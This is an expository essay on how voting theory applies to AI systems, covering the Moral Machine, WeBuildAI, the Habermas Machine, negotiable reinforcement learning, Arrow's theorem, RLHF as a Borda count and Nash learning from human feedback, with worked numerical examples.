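The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups of people or animals the car should kill. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each, to build a system that could choose for such a car when every technical and legal option has failed (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017).

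The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many children or doctors die and whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. The researchers estimated the 23 weights that best explain each visitor's answers. These weights give a utility for any outcome, including ones the visitor never saw. The model also adds random noise, so a visitor usually, but not always, picks the outcome with the higher utility. The researchers averaged the weights over all the visitors in advance, because a car can't evaluate 1.3 million models in a split second. The system chooses the outcome with the highest utility on these average weights.

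They also proved that after the averaging, the outcome with the highest average utility is among the winners under any voting rule the car might use, provided the rule treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for rising in someone's ranking. Borda's rule, plurality and Copeland's rule all qualify. The result holds because if outcome A has a higher average utility than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as likely in the averaged model as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

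That proof doesn't settle which rule to use, because averaging removes the disagreement among people that can lead the rules to different choices. The averaged model represents one typical taste with noise around it, which doesn't fit a population with two camps. In the village, 51 people rank the sites A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. Nobody ranks them B, A, C or A, C, B, which are the same two orders with A and B swapped. Neither A nor B passes the swapping test, so the two rules can choose different sites.

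Averaging the weights adds utilities, which requires a common unit. Here the unit is the amount of noise, which the model assumes is the same for everyone, so people who answer consistently get larger utilities than people who waver. Suppose 70 people choose A over B 75% of the time and 30 people choose B over A 99% of the time. In this model, A is worth 0.67 more than B to each of the 70, and B is worth 2.33 more than A to each of the 30. B wins on total utility by 69.8 to 47.2, although A would get 52.8% of the answers. Consistent answers may sometimes reflect strong feeling, but they can also come from following a simple rule, such as always saving the larger group.

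Noothigattu and colleagues measured how often the averaging changes the result. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the visitors' separate models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. Conflicts like the one above therefore seem to be uncommon in this data. But this only compares two calculations, and the separate models may be inaccurate. In a simulation with 20 voters, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers per voter did so 92.4% of the time. Real visitors gave 14 answers each, though the researchers expect much of the error to cancel out over so many people.

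These figures don't show whether the choices are ethical. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) questions the use of such dilemmas to test this. Visitors to a website may share a prejudice about whose life matters, and averaging their answers would not remove it.

For a kidney exchange project from the same period, Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient, and used the answers to choose between plans that match equally many patients with donors. Their weights reflect how often people prefer one type to another, so a share of votes became a measure of value. Noothigattu and colleagues objected that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't mean treating the young patient is worth nine times as much. Their own model would put the gap at 1.28 units, a figure that also depends on an assumption about noise.

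### Food donations and predicted votes

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, must decide which of several hundred organisations gets each food donation. In a project called WeBuildAI, published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues fitted a model to each of a few dozen people with a stake in the decision, including donors, volunteers, staff and recipients. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into a list of recommendations.

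Participants also decided how much weight each stakeholder group's votes should have, and gave the most to the non-profit's own staff. This unequal weighting breaks May's anonymity condition. It is easier to defend here than in an election because the staff know the most about how deliveries work, but recipients arguably have more at stake.

The case for Borda was that the votes are predictions and some of them are wrong. In related work from 2019, Anson Kahng, Lee and colleagues proved that Borda's rule is robust to such errors, meaning that it tends to give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones, and that rules which follow pairwise majorities are not. Borda is robust because it uses many comparisons. With 300 recipients, each person's ranking adds 299 comparisons to a recipient's Borda score, so independent mistakes mostly cancel. The result of a pairwise majority rule can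 depend on a single nearly tied contest, which a few mistakes can reverse.

Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident that their models represented them, and that the process improved how donations were distributed. These results are encouraging for letting people build models that vote for them, but they are weaker evidence for Borda's rule in particular, because another rule might have done as well with the same models.

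### The Habermas Machine and Schulze's rule

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to write statements that a divided group could endorse. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants in the UK first wrote down their opinions on a subject such as immigration or childcare. The system drafted group statements, which the participants ranked and criticised, and then wrote revised versions for a final ranking.

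The system writes many more drafts than people could read. To choose which ones to show, it simulates an election by predicting how each participant would rank the drafts and combining those rankings with a Condorcet-consistent rule that Markus Schulze devised in the 1990s. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists organisations that use the rule for internal votes, including the Wikimedia Foundation and the Debian software project.

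An example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, shows how the rule works. Suppose 23 people rank three drafts: 4 rank them A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A.

1. Count the head-to-head contests. A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13, and C beats A with 15, so there is a majority cycle.
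2. Find the strongest chain of wins from each draft to each other draft, where a chain is only as strong as the win with the fewest votes. A's chain to B is its direct win, with a strength of 12. B has no direct win over A, but it beats C with 13 votes and C beats A with 15, so B's chain to A has a strength of 13.
3. Rank one draft above another if its chain to the other is stronger than the chain back. B ranks above A by 13 to 12. It also ranks above C by 13 to 12, because C can reach B only through A. So B wins.

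A draft that beats every other head-to-head always comes first, because no chain of wins can lead to it. On these ballots, the Borda count would choose C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20, and instant-runoff voting would choose A.

*Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) counts Schulze's rule among the very few that are Condorcet consistent, ignore near-copies, and never make an option lose because it rose in someone's ranking. Ignoring near-copies is useful here because a language model that writes many drafts on one subject will often produce them. Under Borda's rule, a slightly clumsier copy of a draft could make the original win, as site C can make site B win in the village example.

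The work on food donations is evidence against using a pairwise rule in the Habermas Machine, because the machine's first election also uses predicted rankings and pairwise rules handle prediction errors badly. The damage is probably limited, since the participants themselves rank the drafts that reach them. Borda's rule makes more sense for choosing among hundreds of distinct charities with no chance to ask everyone, while Schulze's makes more sense for choosing among many similar drafts when people are available to check the result.

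The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of comparisons, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the procedure, but not when people only read each other's opinions. *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024) quotes the researchers' finding that the statements prominently included dissenting views rather than simply appealing to the majority.

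The comparison with human mediators tests the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much Schulze's rule contributed. The attention to dissent probably came from the drafting and the critiques, because no pairwise rule gives a minority anything once the majority's preferred option is on the list. If a draft can include both sides' main concerns, a vote may have much less to decide. An earlier system by some of the same researchers was closer to the utilitarian rule, because it added up predicted approval instead of holding pairwise contests.

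### When two owners disagree about the facts

Other researchers started from Harsanyi's theorem, by which a group with shared beliefs should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They asked what a jointly owned AI system should do for its principals, the people or countries it decides for. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had in mind two nations that might share a powerful system instead of racing to build rival ones. He found that principals who expect different things to happen would not agree on a sum with fixed weights.

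His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, they get 20 each. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so before they see the cake they both prefer this arrangement to sharing.

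No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is above two thirds, a robot that maximises the weighted sum gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If her share is below one third, it gives the cake to Bob. In between, it cuts the cake in half. At either boundary, two of these choices tie, but the robot still can't give Alice and Bob 27 each.

The weights have to change with what the robot observes. The robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to the observation. If the weights start equal, a red cake gives Alice 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 90% and 10% of the total. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and sharing it scores 20. If Alice and Bob had been only 60% sure of their predictions, her weight would have risen to 60%. Giving her the whole cake would then have scored 0.6 × 30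 = 18, so the robot would still have cut it in half.

Critch and Russell (2017) give the general theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, judged by each principal's own beliefs. Every such policy must evaluate each principal's utility using that principal's beliefs, and shift weight towards the principals whose beliefs better predict the evidence. To prove this, they imagine a coin toss, with chances equal to the starting weights, that decides whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. A robot that maximises expected utility on this assumption updates its belief about the coin as evidence arrives, and that belief gives the new weights. If the principals share the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the robot maximises Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

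In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell also built a simple agent of this kind, which settled such bets in a small test environment.

The obvious objection is that Bob needs food just as much after being wrong about a colour. The shifts in weight also accumulate. If Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 60% and Bob gives each 40%, her weight grows by a factor of 1.5 relative to his every time, and she ends with over 98% of the total. People often predict badly because they have had less education or worse information, so a system like this could give almost no weight to the people who were already worst off.

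Bob agreed to the bet expecting to win, but the two of them agreed only because they made incompatible predictions. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while sharing would have given them 40 in total. So the policy they both prefer beforehand has a smaller sum of utilities in every possible outcome. Someone who adds up utilities because they care about how people's lives actually go should reject the bet, even though that overrules a unanimous preference. This seems to me a good reason to restrict the theorem to principals who can look after themselves, such as companies writing a contract.

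Critch and Russell note that even then, the arrangement works only if the principals remain willing to honour it after one of them has lost. It also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. Critch adds that Pareto optimality is far from enough, since a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal. The principals still have to bargain over the starting weights, and both may lie about their beliefs to get better terms.

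### Does Arrow's theorem rule out democratic AI?

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to the training of language models on people's judgements. He argued from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every rater equally, and from Sen's that no model can be aligned with everyone.

The first conclusion is right if the emphasis is on "unique". Borda's rule and pairwise majority voting both treat every rater equally, and Arrow's theorem only implies that each must fail one of Arrow's other conditions. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality picks answer 2 and instant-runoff voting picks answer 1, though Mishra's text seems to swap the two winners. Pairwise majorities form a cycle. A developer has to choose a rule but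 could defend more than one.

To illustrate Sen's theorem, Mishra imagines two raters and three answers about a political party: it is fascist, it isn't, or it is complicated. The first rater prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". The second prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". Mishra lets the first rater decide between "complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "complicated" and "not fascist". But this example contains no contradiction, because choosing "not fascist" is consistent with both raters' decisions and with the only preference they share, which is for "complicated" over "fascist".

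The conflict would appear if the second rater ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" third. Both raters would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", and any answer the model gave would violate either that shared preference or one rater's right to decide. But it is hard to see why one rater should get to decide, as a private matter, what a model tells the public about a party.

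Mishra's recommendations are more useful than the impossibility claims. He wants developers to publish the voting rule they use, as they publish other facts about a model, and to build models for narrower groups of users. Publishing the rule would let outsiders check whether a surprising result came from the raters or from how the developer combined their answers.

Conitzer and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same theorem. They said the way to avoid dictators and vetoes is to weaken Arrow's independence condition. Economists have studied many methods that do this since 1950, so developers don't need to invent their own. Conitzer and colleagues expected these methods to bring fairer systems, more accurate answers on questions of fact, and wider acceptance.

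They also pointed out choices that an election doesn't involve. The options might be single answers, or sets of probabilities for giving each answer, so that the model doesn't always take the same side. A rule that picks several winners could supply a list of different views on a controversial question. Someone also has to choose the raters first, perhaps by lot, as for a citizens' assembly.

I find this more convincing than Mishra's reading, though it leaves a good deal unresolved. The accuracy benefit depends on the strong assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, and a developer advised to use social choice still has to decide which rule to use. In Conitzer and colleagues' 23-voter example, three well-known rules pick three different winners.

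### What AI developers do when users disagree

In 2025 and 2026, the large developers' main published documents set out whose instructions take priority. The developers don't hold a vote on each answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, has a "chain of command". Some of OpenAI's rules come first, and nobody can override them. The instructions of businesses that build products on the model come next, followed by those of users. Defaults, such as tone, come last and apply unless somebody asks for something else.

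Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar order. Claude generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses, then to users, although businesses can't remove certain protections for users. On contested political questions, Claude by default gives balanced information and doesn't volunteer an opinion.

In Arrow's framework, an order of this kind is close to a serial dictatorship, in which the first person's preferences decide everything they care about, the second person decides what is left, and so on. Such a rule is consistent, requires no comparison of utilities, and satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the one against dictators. It works well for things that affect only the user, since each user comes last but decides most of what is left. However, it gives users no say over the rules at the top.

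Developers have sometimes consulted the public about those rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations favoured proposals with support across groups with different opinions. They scored each proposal by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which differs from both majority voting and the sum of utilities. Suppose one group has 80% of the people and another has 20%. If 95% of the first group and 10% of the second accept a principle, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.095. A principle that 60% of each group accept scores 0.36 and ranks higher. This protects minorities, but it makes the result depend on how the software sorts people into groups.

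Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later took one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution of its public models. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people from several countries, who judged answers to sensitive questions. Most of their views agreed with the *Model Spec*. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes to the document and decided against others, so the public's role was advisory, as it was at Anthropic.

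Who takes part in such an exercise may matter as much as how the votes are combined. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained versions of Meta's Llama models on answers from different sets of raters. One set was a panel of 145 people, drawn by lot to match the US population in age, religion, education and four other respects. The researchers then tested how well each version followed 75 principles from the 2023 consultation. The version trained on the panel did better than one trained on all the raters. It came first under all six ways of combining the test results, including Borda's and Copeland's rules, so the choice of rule didn't change the winner. The panel version's success isn't surprising, since the principles also came from a sample meant to represent Americans. The researchers also trained on only one such panel.

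Even when users can adjust their own assistants, the limits that apply to everyone remain a collective decision, because the people a user could harm aren't in the conversation. The defaults also remain a collective decision, since many users never change them and new users haven't had the chance. A single result that affects everyone, such as a food donation or a joint statement, can't be personalised. Somebody also has to decide how much authority each level in the chain of command gets, and at present the companies do.

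## Training on pairwise comparisons as a Borda count, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Under idealised conditions, this training combines conflicting judgements by Borda's rule.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers, and it has three steps.

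1. Collect comparisons. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a person, usually called a rater or labeller, picks the better of two. Some raters rank a longer list. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, quote OpenAI researchers who gave raters between four and nine responses to rank, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per list.
2. Fit a reward model, a function that gives each response one score. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r(A) is A's score. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, it is 95%. The developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual answers most probable.
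3. Train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If the third step works perfectly, it multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers choose β, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.5 more than the other, the higher-scoring response ends up 1.6 times as likely when β is 1 and 148 times as likely when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects on what the model writes.

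The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single shared scale. Like the averaged model for self-driving cars, it doesn't fit a population such as the village, where people disagree because they want different things.

### Why the scores follow Borda

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when raters disagree in this way, the scores fitted to their comparisons rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's average share of wins against the other responses. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair comes up equally often, and that each response can have any score regardless of the others' scores.

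Suppose a share *p* of raters prefer response A to response B, and the fitted model predicts a share *q*. The most probable scores minimise a total loss, to which this pair contributes −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Raising A's score slightly changes this contribution at the rate *q* − *p*. At the best fit, these rates must add up to zero over all of A's rivals, because otherwise changing A's score would reduce the total loss. A's average predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual average share, which is its Borda score, and the same is true of every other response.

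To show that the scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda scores, we add a comparison of each response with itself, counted as half a win in both the prediction and the data. This adds the same amount to every response's total and means that every response is compared with the same list. A response with a higher score then has a higher predicted share of wins, so it also has a higher Borda score.

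Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual averages to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that the win rates came from a single scale. Lowell Anderson and others stated the link with Borda's rule in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

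Now suppose A, B and C are three responses and the villagers are the raters. The best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model mispredicts the share for every pair, but each response's average predicted share equals its Borda score. A's predicted shares of 33% and 69% average 51%, and B's 67% and 82% average 74.5%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest reward, although a majority of raters prefer A. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 5, the trained model produces B about 97% of the time.

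This may be good or bad, since B has the larger utility sum in Profile 1 and A has it in Profile 2. But RLHF can also choose a response that is neither the pairwise majority winner nor the one with the largest utility sum. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. B gives 90% of people 3 and the other 10% 1, and C gives everyone 2. A has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and beats both B and C with 60% of the vote. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% with C, so its Borda score is 65% against A's 60%, and the reward model ranks B first.

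RLHF shares Borda's vulnerability to tactical voting. For example, A's supporters could rank B last even if they don't think it is the worst option. They would need to guess that B is A's main rival, which is hard for a hired rater who sees a few unrelated pairs but easier for an organised group of users who rate answers on one topic.

### Two standards in one dataset

Raters can also disagree because they are following different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgements, one on the harmlessness judgements and one on both. They tested each model on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

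| Judgements used | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Nobody chose the compromise in the combined reward model, which would reward a harmful answer to a quarter of these prompts. The people who judged harmlessness would presumably have rejected nearly all of those answers.

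In the original data, dangerous prompts mostly came with harmlessness judgements, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows what happens when nothing in the prompt indicates why raters disagree. It doesn't test the Borda formula itself, because any method that gives each response one score must balance the two standards somehow.

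To fix this, they estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single one, and judge the response by the bottom of its range. This cut the share of harmful responses that scored higher to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. Judging by the bottom of the range also brings the method closer to the rule that favours the worst-off, because a response needs to be acceptable by nearly every standard in the data.

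### Keeping only the majority's answer

When several raters compare the same two responses, developers often keep the majority's answer and discard the others as noise. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do this. In the village, this leaves only labels that rank A over B, A over C and B over C.

The Borda proof works for any set of labels, so the fitted scores now follow each response's share of majority labels. A wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none. Ranking options by their number of pairwise majority wins is Copeland's rule, which always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. The reward model now favours A. (A response that wins every comparison would fit best with an infinite score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which prevents this and leaves the order unchanged.)

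So a routine data-cleaning step changes the voting rule and, in this case, the winner. If raters have the same preferences and only make random errors, the step is harmless because the Borda and majority orders are the same. If raters want different things, the step is a decision to count a 51 to 49 split as much as a unanimous vote, and the person making it may well be an engineer who thinks of it as removing errors.

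### Rivals and paraphrases

A response's Borda score depends on the responses it is compared with, and in RLHF the language model writes those responses. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for this case. If developers draw both responses in each pair at random from the model's output, a response's score rises with its average share of wins against that output.

In the village example, B therefore outranks A as long as C makes up more than 2% of the responses. If a developer later collects new comparisons from an improved model that almost never writes C, the new reward model will favour A, although no rater has changed their mind. This again violates Arrow's independence condition, but here the options come from the system being trained rather than from a list of candidates.

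Because Borda scores are sensitive to near-copies, adding a paraphrase of one response can change which other response ranks first. Suppose 70% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. A leads with a Borda score, or average win rate, of 70% to B's 65%. Now the model writes C a second time in slightly different words, and raters are evenly split between the two versions. A still wins 70% of its comparisons, but B now wins 30% against A and 100% against each version of C, an average of 77%. B therefore passes A, even though no rater ranks either version of C first.

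Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but near-duplicates are harder to find. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that the standard method is sensitive to them and proposed a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe. The correction represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. It weights each response by the share of random locations in that space that are nearer to it than to any other response. Two near-duplicates split the region that one would have alone, so each gets about half the weight. In the example, the correction returns A to first place if A, B and C occupy equal regions.

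The guarantee holds only if a small move in this space never changes raters' preferences by much. This assumption is reasonable for paraphrases, but "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are almost the same text, and every rater may prefer the same one. The correction therefore requires someone to design a distance measure that distinguishes changes in meaning from changes in wording.

### When the scores overrule everyone

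The discussion so far has assumed that each response can have any score. In practice, one function has to score every response to every prompt, including ones that no rater has seen, so its scores can't vary independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a function can rank one response below another that every rater likes less.

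Ge and colleagues studied linear reward functions, which multiply each number describing a response by a weight and add the results. Suppose two numbers describe each response, one for detail and one for politeness, both measured from an arbitrary zero. Sixty per cent of raters give detail a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 3. The other 40% dislike detail (a weight of −1) and don't care about politeness (a weight of 0). The six responses below follow their design, and the last column comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the raters' comparisons.

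| Response | Detail | Politeness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A2 | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C1. The 60% prefer it because it is more polite, and the 40% because it is less detailed. But the fitted score is higher for C1.

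The fit has only two adjustable weights, and their best values are about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for politeness. To put C2 above C1, the weight on politeness would have to be more than twice the weight on detail. That would worsen the fit for the many comparisons between the A or B responses and the C responses. Those comparisons have much larger differences in detail and politeness, so they influence the weights more than the single comparison on which everyone agrees. If each response had its own free score, C2's score could be raised without affecting the rest, and a Borda count would rank C2 above C1.

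The two responses in the example are nearly identical, so confusing them does little harm. The weights are a bigger worry, because the reward model will use them to score new responses. A response with one unit less detail than C1 and half a unit more politeness is worth 0.5 more than C1 to the majority and 1 more to the minority, but its fitted score is 0.18 lower. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that raters rarely all agree, but they argue that every standard voting rule respects unanimous preferences, so a method that doesn't fails a very weak requirement.

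The proof covers every method that minimises a convex loss of the usual kinds, not only the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting majority labels solves only part of the problem. With a linear reward function, it recovers the majorities' ranking whenever some choice of weights can produce it. But Ge and colleagues also proved that no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimity. When no choice of weights produces the majorities' ranking, the rule has to go against at least one majority, and it has no information about whether that majority was 51% or everyone.

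They propose a rule based on Copeland's, which ranks responses by their number of pairwise majority wins. Their rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. First place goes to the response with the most wins among those that can come first in such a ranking. The rule then fills second place the same way, and so on. In the example, the majorities rank the responses A1, A2, B1, B2, C2, C1. The 60%'s own weights can produce this ranking, so the rule returns it.

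The rule always respects unanimity, returns the majorities' ranking when some weights produce it, and puts a response first if most raters do. Raising the winner in someone's ranking never makes it lose. But two groups that separately arrive at the same ranking may get a different one when they pool their votes, a problem similar to the merging failures of Condorcet's rule. Using the rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which way each majority goes, and that is hard to learn when each rater compares only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues present their work as theory and don't claim that the rule trains better models.

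Reward models at the large companies are usually more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed numbers, but Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy extended the unanimity failure to richer reward functions in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). For the linear case, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a practical algorithm that violates unanimous preferences and majority rankings less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit, on both artificial and real comparisons. It is not yet known whether the algorithm can work for non-linear reward models.

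### Does RLHF find the majority winner after all?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it violates so many basic conditions. They argue that the bad cases arise only when several people judge the same pair, which developers rarely pay for. They assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of responses, possibly a different rater for each pair, and that each response can have any score. Under these assumptions, they prove that the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one.

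With one label per pair, each comparison is a win or a loss, as it is after majority labelling. A response that beats every other has the highest Borda score, because it has won all its comparisons and every other response has lost at least one.

The assumption about cost is plausible, since a second rater for every pair would double the bill. But the "Condorcet winner" in the theorem is the response that wins all its comparisons in the labels the developer collected, which may not be the response a majority of people would choose. In the village, suppose a different randomly chosen person compares each pair. B always beats C, while A has a 51% chance of beating each of the others. B then wins both its comparisons 49% of the time, A wins both only 26% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 25% of the time. The reward model fits these labels, so about three times in four it fails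 to put A, the village's actual Condorcet winner, first.

If one rater ranks the whole list, as at OpenAI, the labels can't form a cycle, but the theorem then guarantees only that the rater's favourite gets the top score. That favourite is A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%, so the outcome is much like letting a randomly chosen villager decide.

The assumption of free scores causes another problem. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it learns about one prompt from labels on similar ones. If the village's disagreement recurs across thousands of similar prompts, with one label per pair each time, about 51% of the labels will favour responses like A over responses like B. A reward model that treats these prompts alike is in effect trained on thousands of votes on the same three pairs, so the result is again a Borda count, which B wins.

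The theorem is correct, but it explains little about why RLHF works. A more likely explanation is that raters largely agree on most of the tasks where it has succeeded, and almost any rule gives a good result when people agree. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency they found "largely incidental". They advise developers who collect several labels per pair to fit the majority labels. They prove that if each response has a free score and raters give complete rankings, this method always respects unanimity and picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

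Following that advice takes many raters when opinion is closely divided. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a majority vote of three raters will pick that response 78% of the time. If the split is 51 to 49, three raters will pick the more popular response only 51.5% of the time, and a developer would need nearly 7,000 raters to label that one pair correctly 95% of the time.

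## Training toward the pairwise majority winner, 2023 to 2026

A reward model gives each response one score, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed doing without scores in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024, first circulated in 2023). Their method, Nash learning, trains a language model towards responses that no alternative beats in head-to-head comparisons.

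### A game between two policies

Nash learning starts with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can begin with an existing language model, prompt it to pick the better of two responses, and correct it using people's comparisons. With enough data, the preference model can learn that A beats B with 51% of the village's votes, while the best-fitting reward model predicts 33%.

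Unlike a reward model's scores, its estimate for A against B doesn't depend on how often C appears in the data. Developers can therefore keep the preference model as the language model changes, and add new comparisons to it. (With limited data, it will still be less accurate about kinds of response it has rarely seen.)

The second stage is a game between two policies. A policy is a language model treated as a set of probabilities, one for each response it might write to a prompt. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the payoff for each is the chance that a random person prefers its answer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can raise its payoff by switching to another policy.

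This is the game that defines maximal lotteries, with policies in place of lotteries. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a single prompt, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. It therefore always writes A in the village example, and writes each response a third of the time in the three-voter cycle.

An example adapted from Munos and colleagues shows how Nash learning differs from RLHF. Suppose raters fall into three groups: 30% prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2. Each rater chooses at random within the other two pairs. The majorities form a cycle, and answer 1 has a slightly higher Borda score than the others, so RLHF without a penalty always produces answer 1. Nash learning produces the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If the first group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, RLHF switches entirely to answer 2, while the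 Nash probabilities only shift to 32%, 32% and 36%.

### What the penalty changes

In practice, Nash learning, like RLHF, penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. This helps because the preference model is most reliable for the kind of response it was trained on, and the starting model may be known to be safe. Each side's score is reduced by τ times its policy's divergence from the starting model. This divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the starting model. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

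In that equilibrium, a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(w/τ), where w is its chance of beating a response drawn from the equilibrium policy. If the village's three responses start equally likely, the results are as follows.

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 38.5% | 27.6% |
| 0.1 | 46.5% | 50.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | under 0.1% |
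| 0.001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

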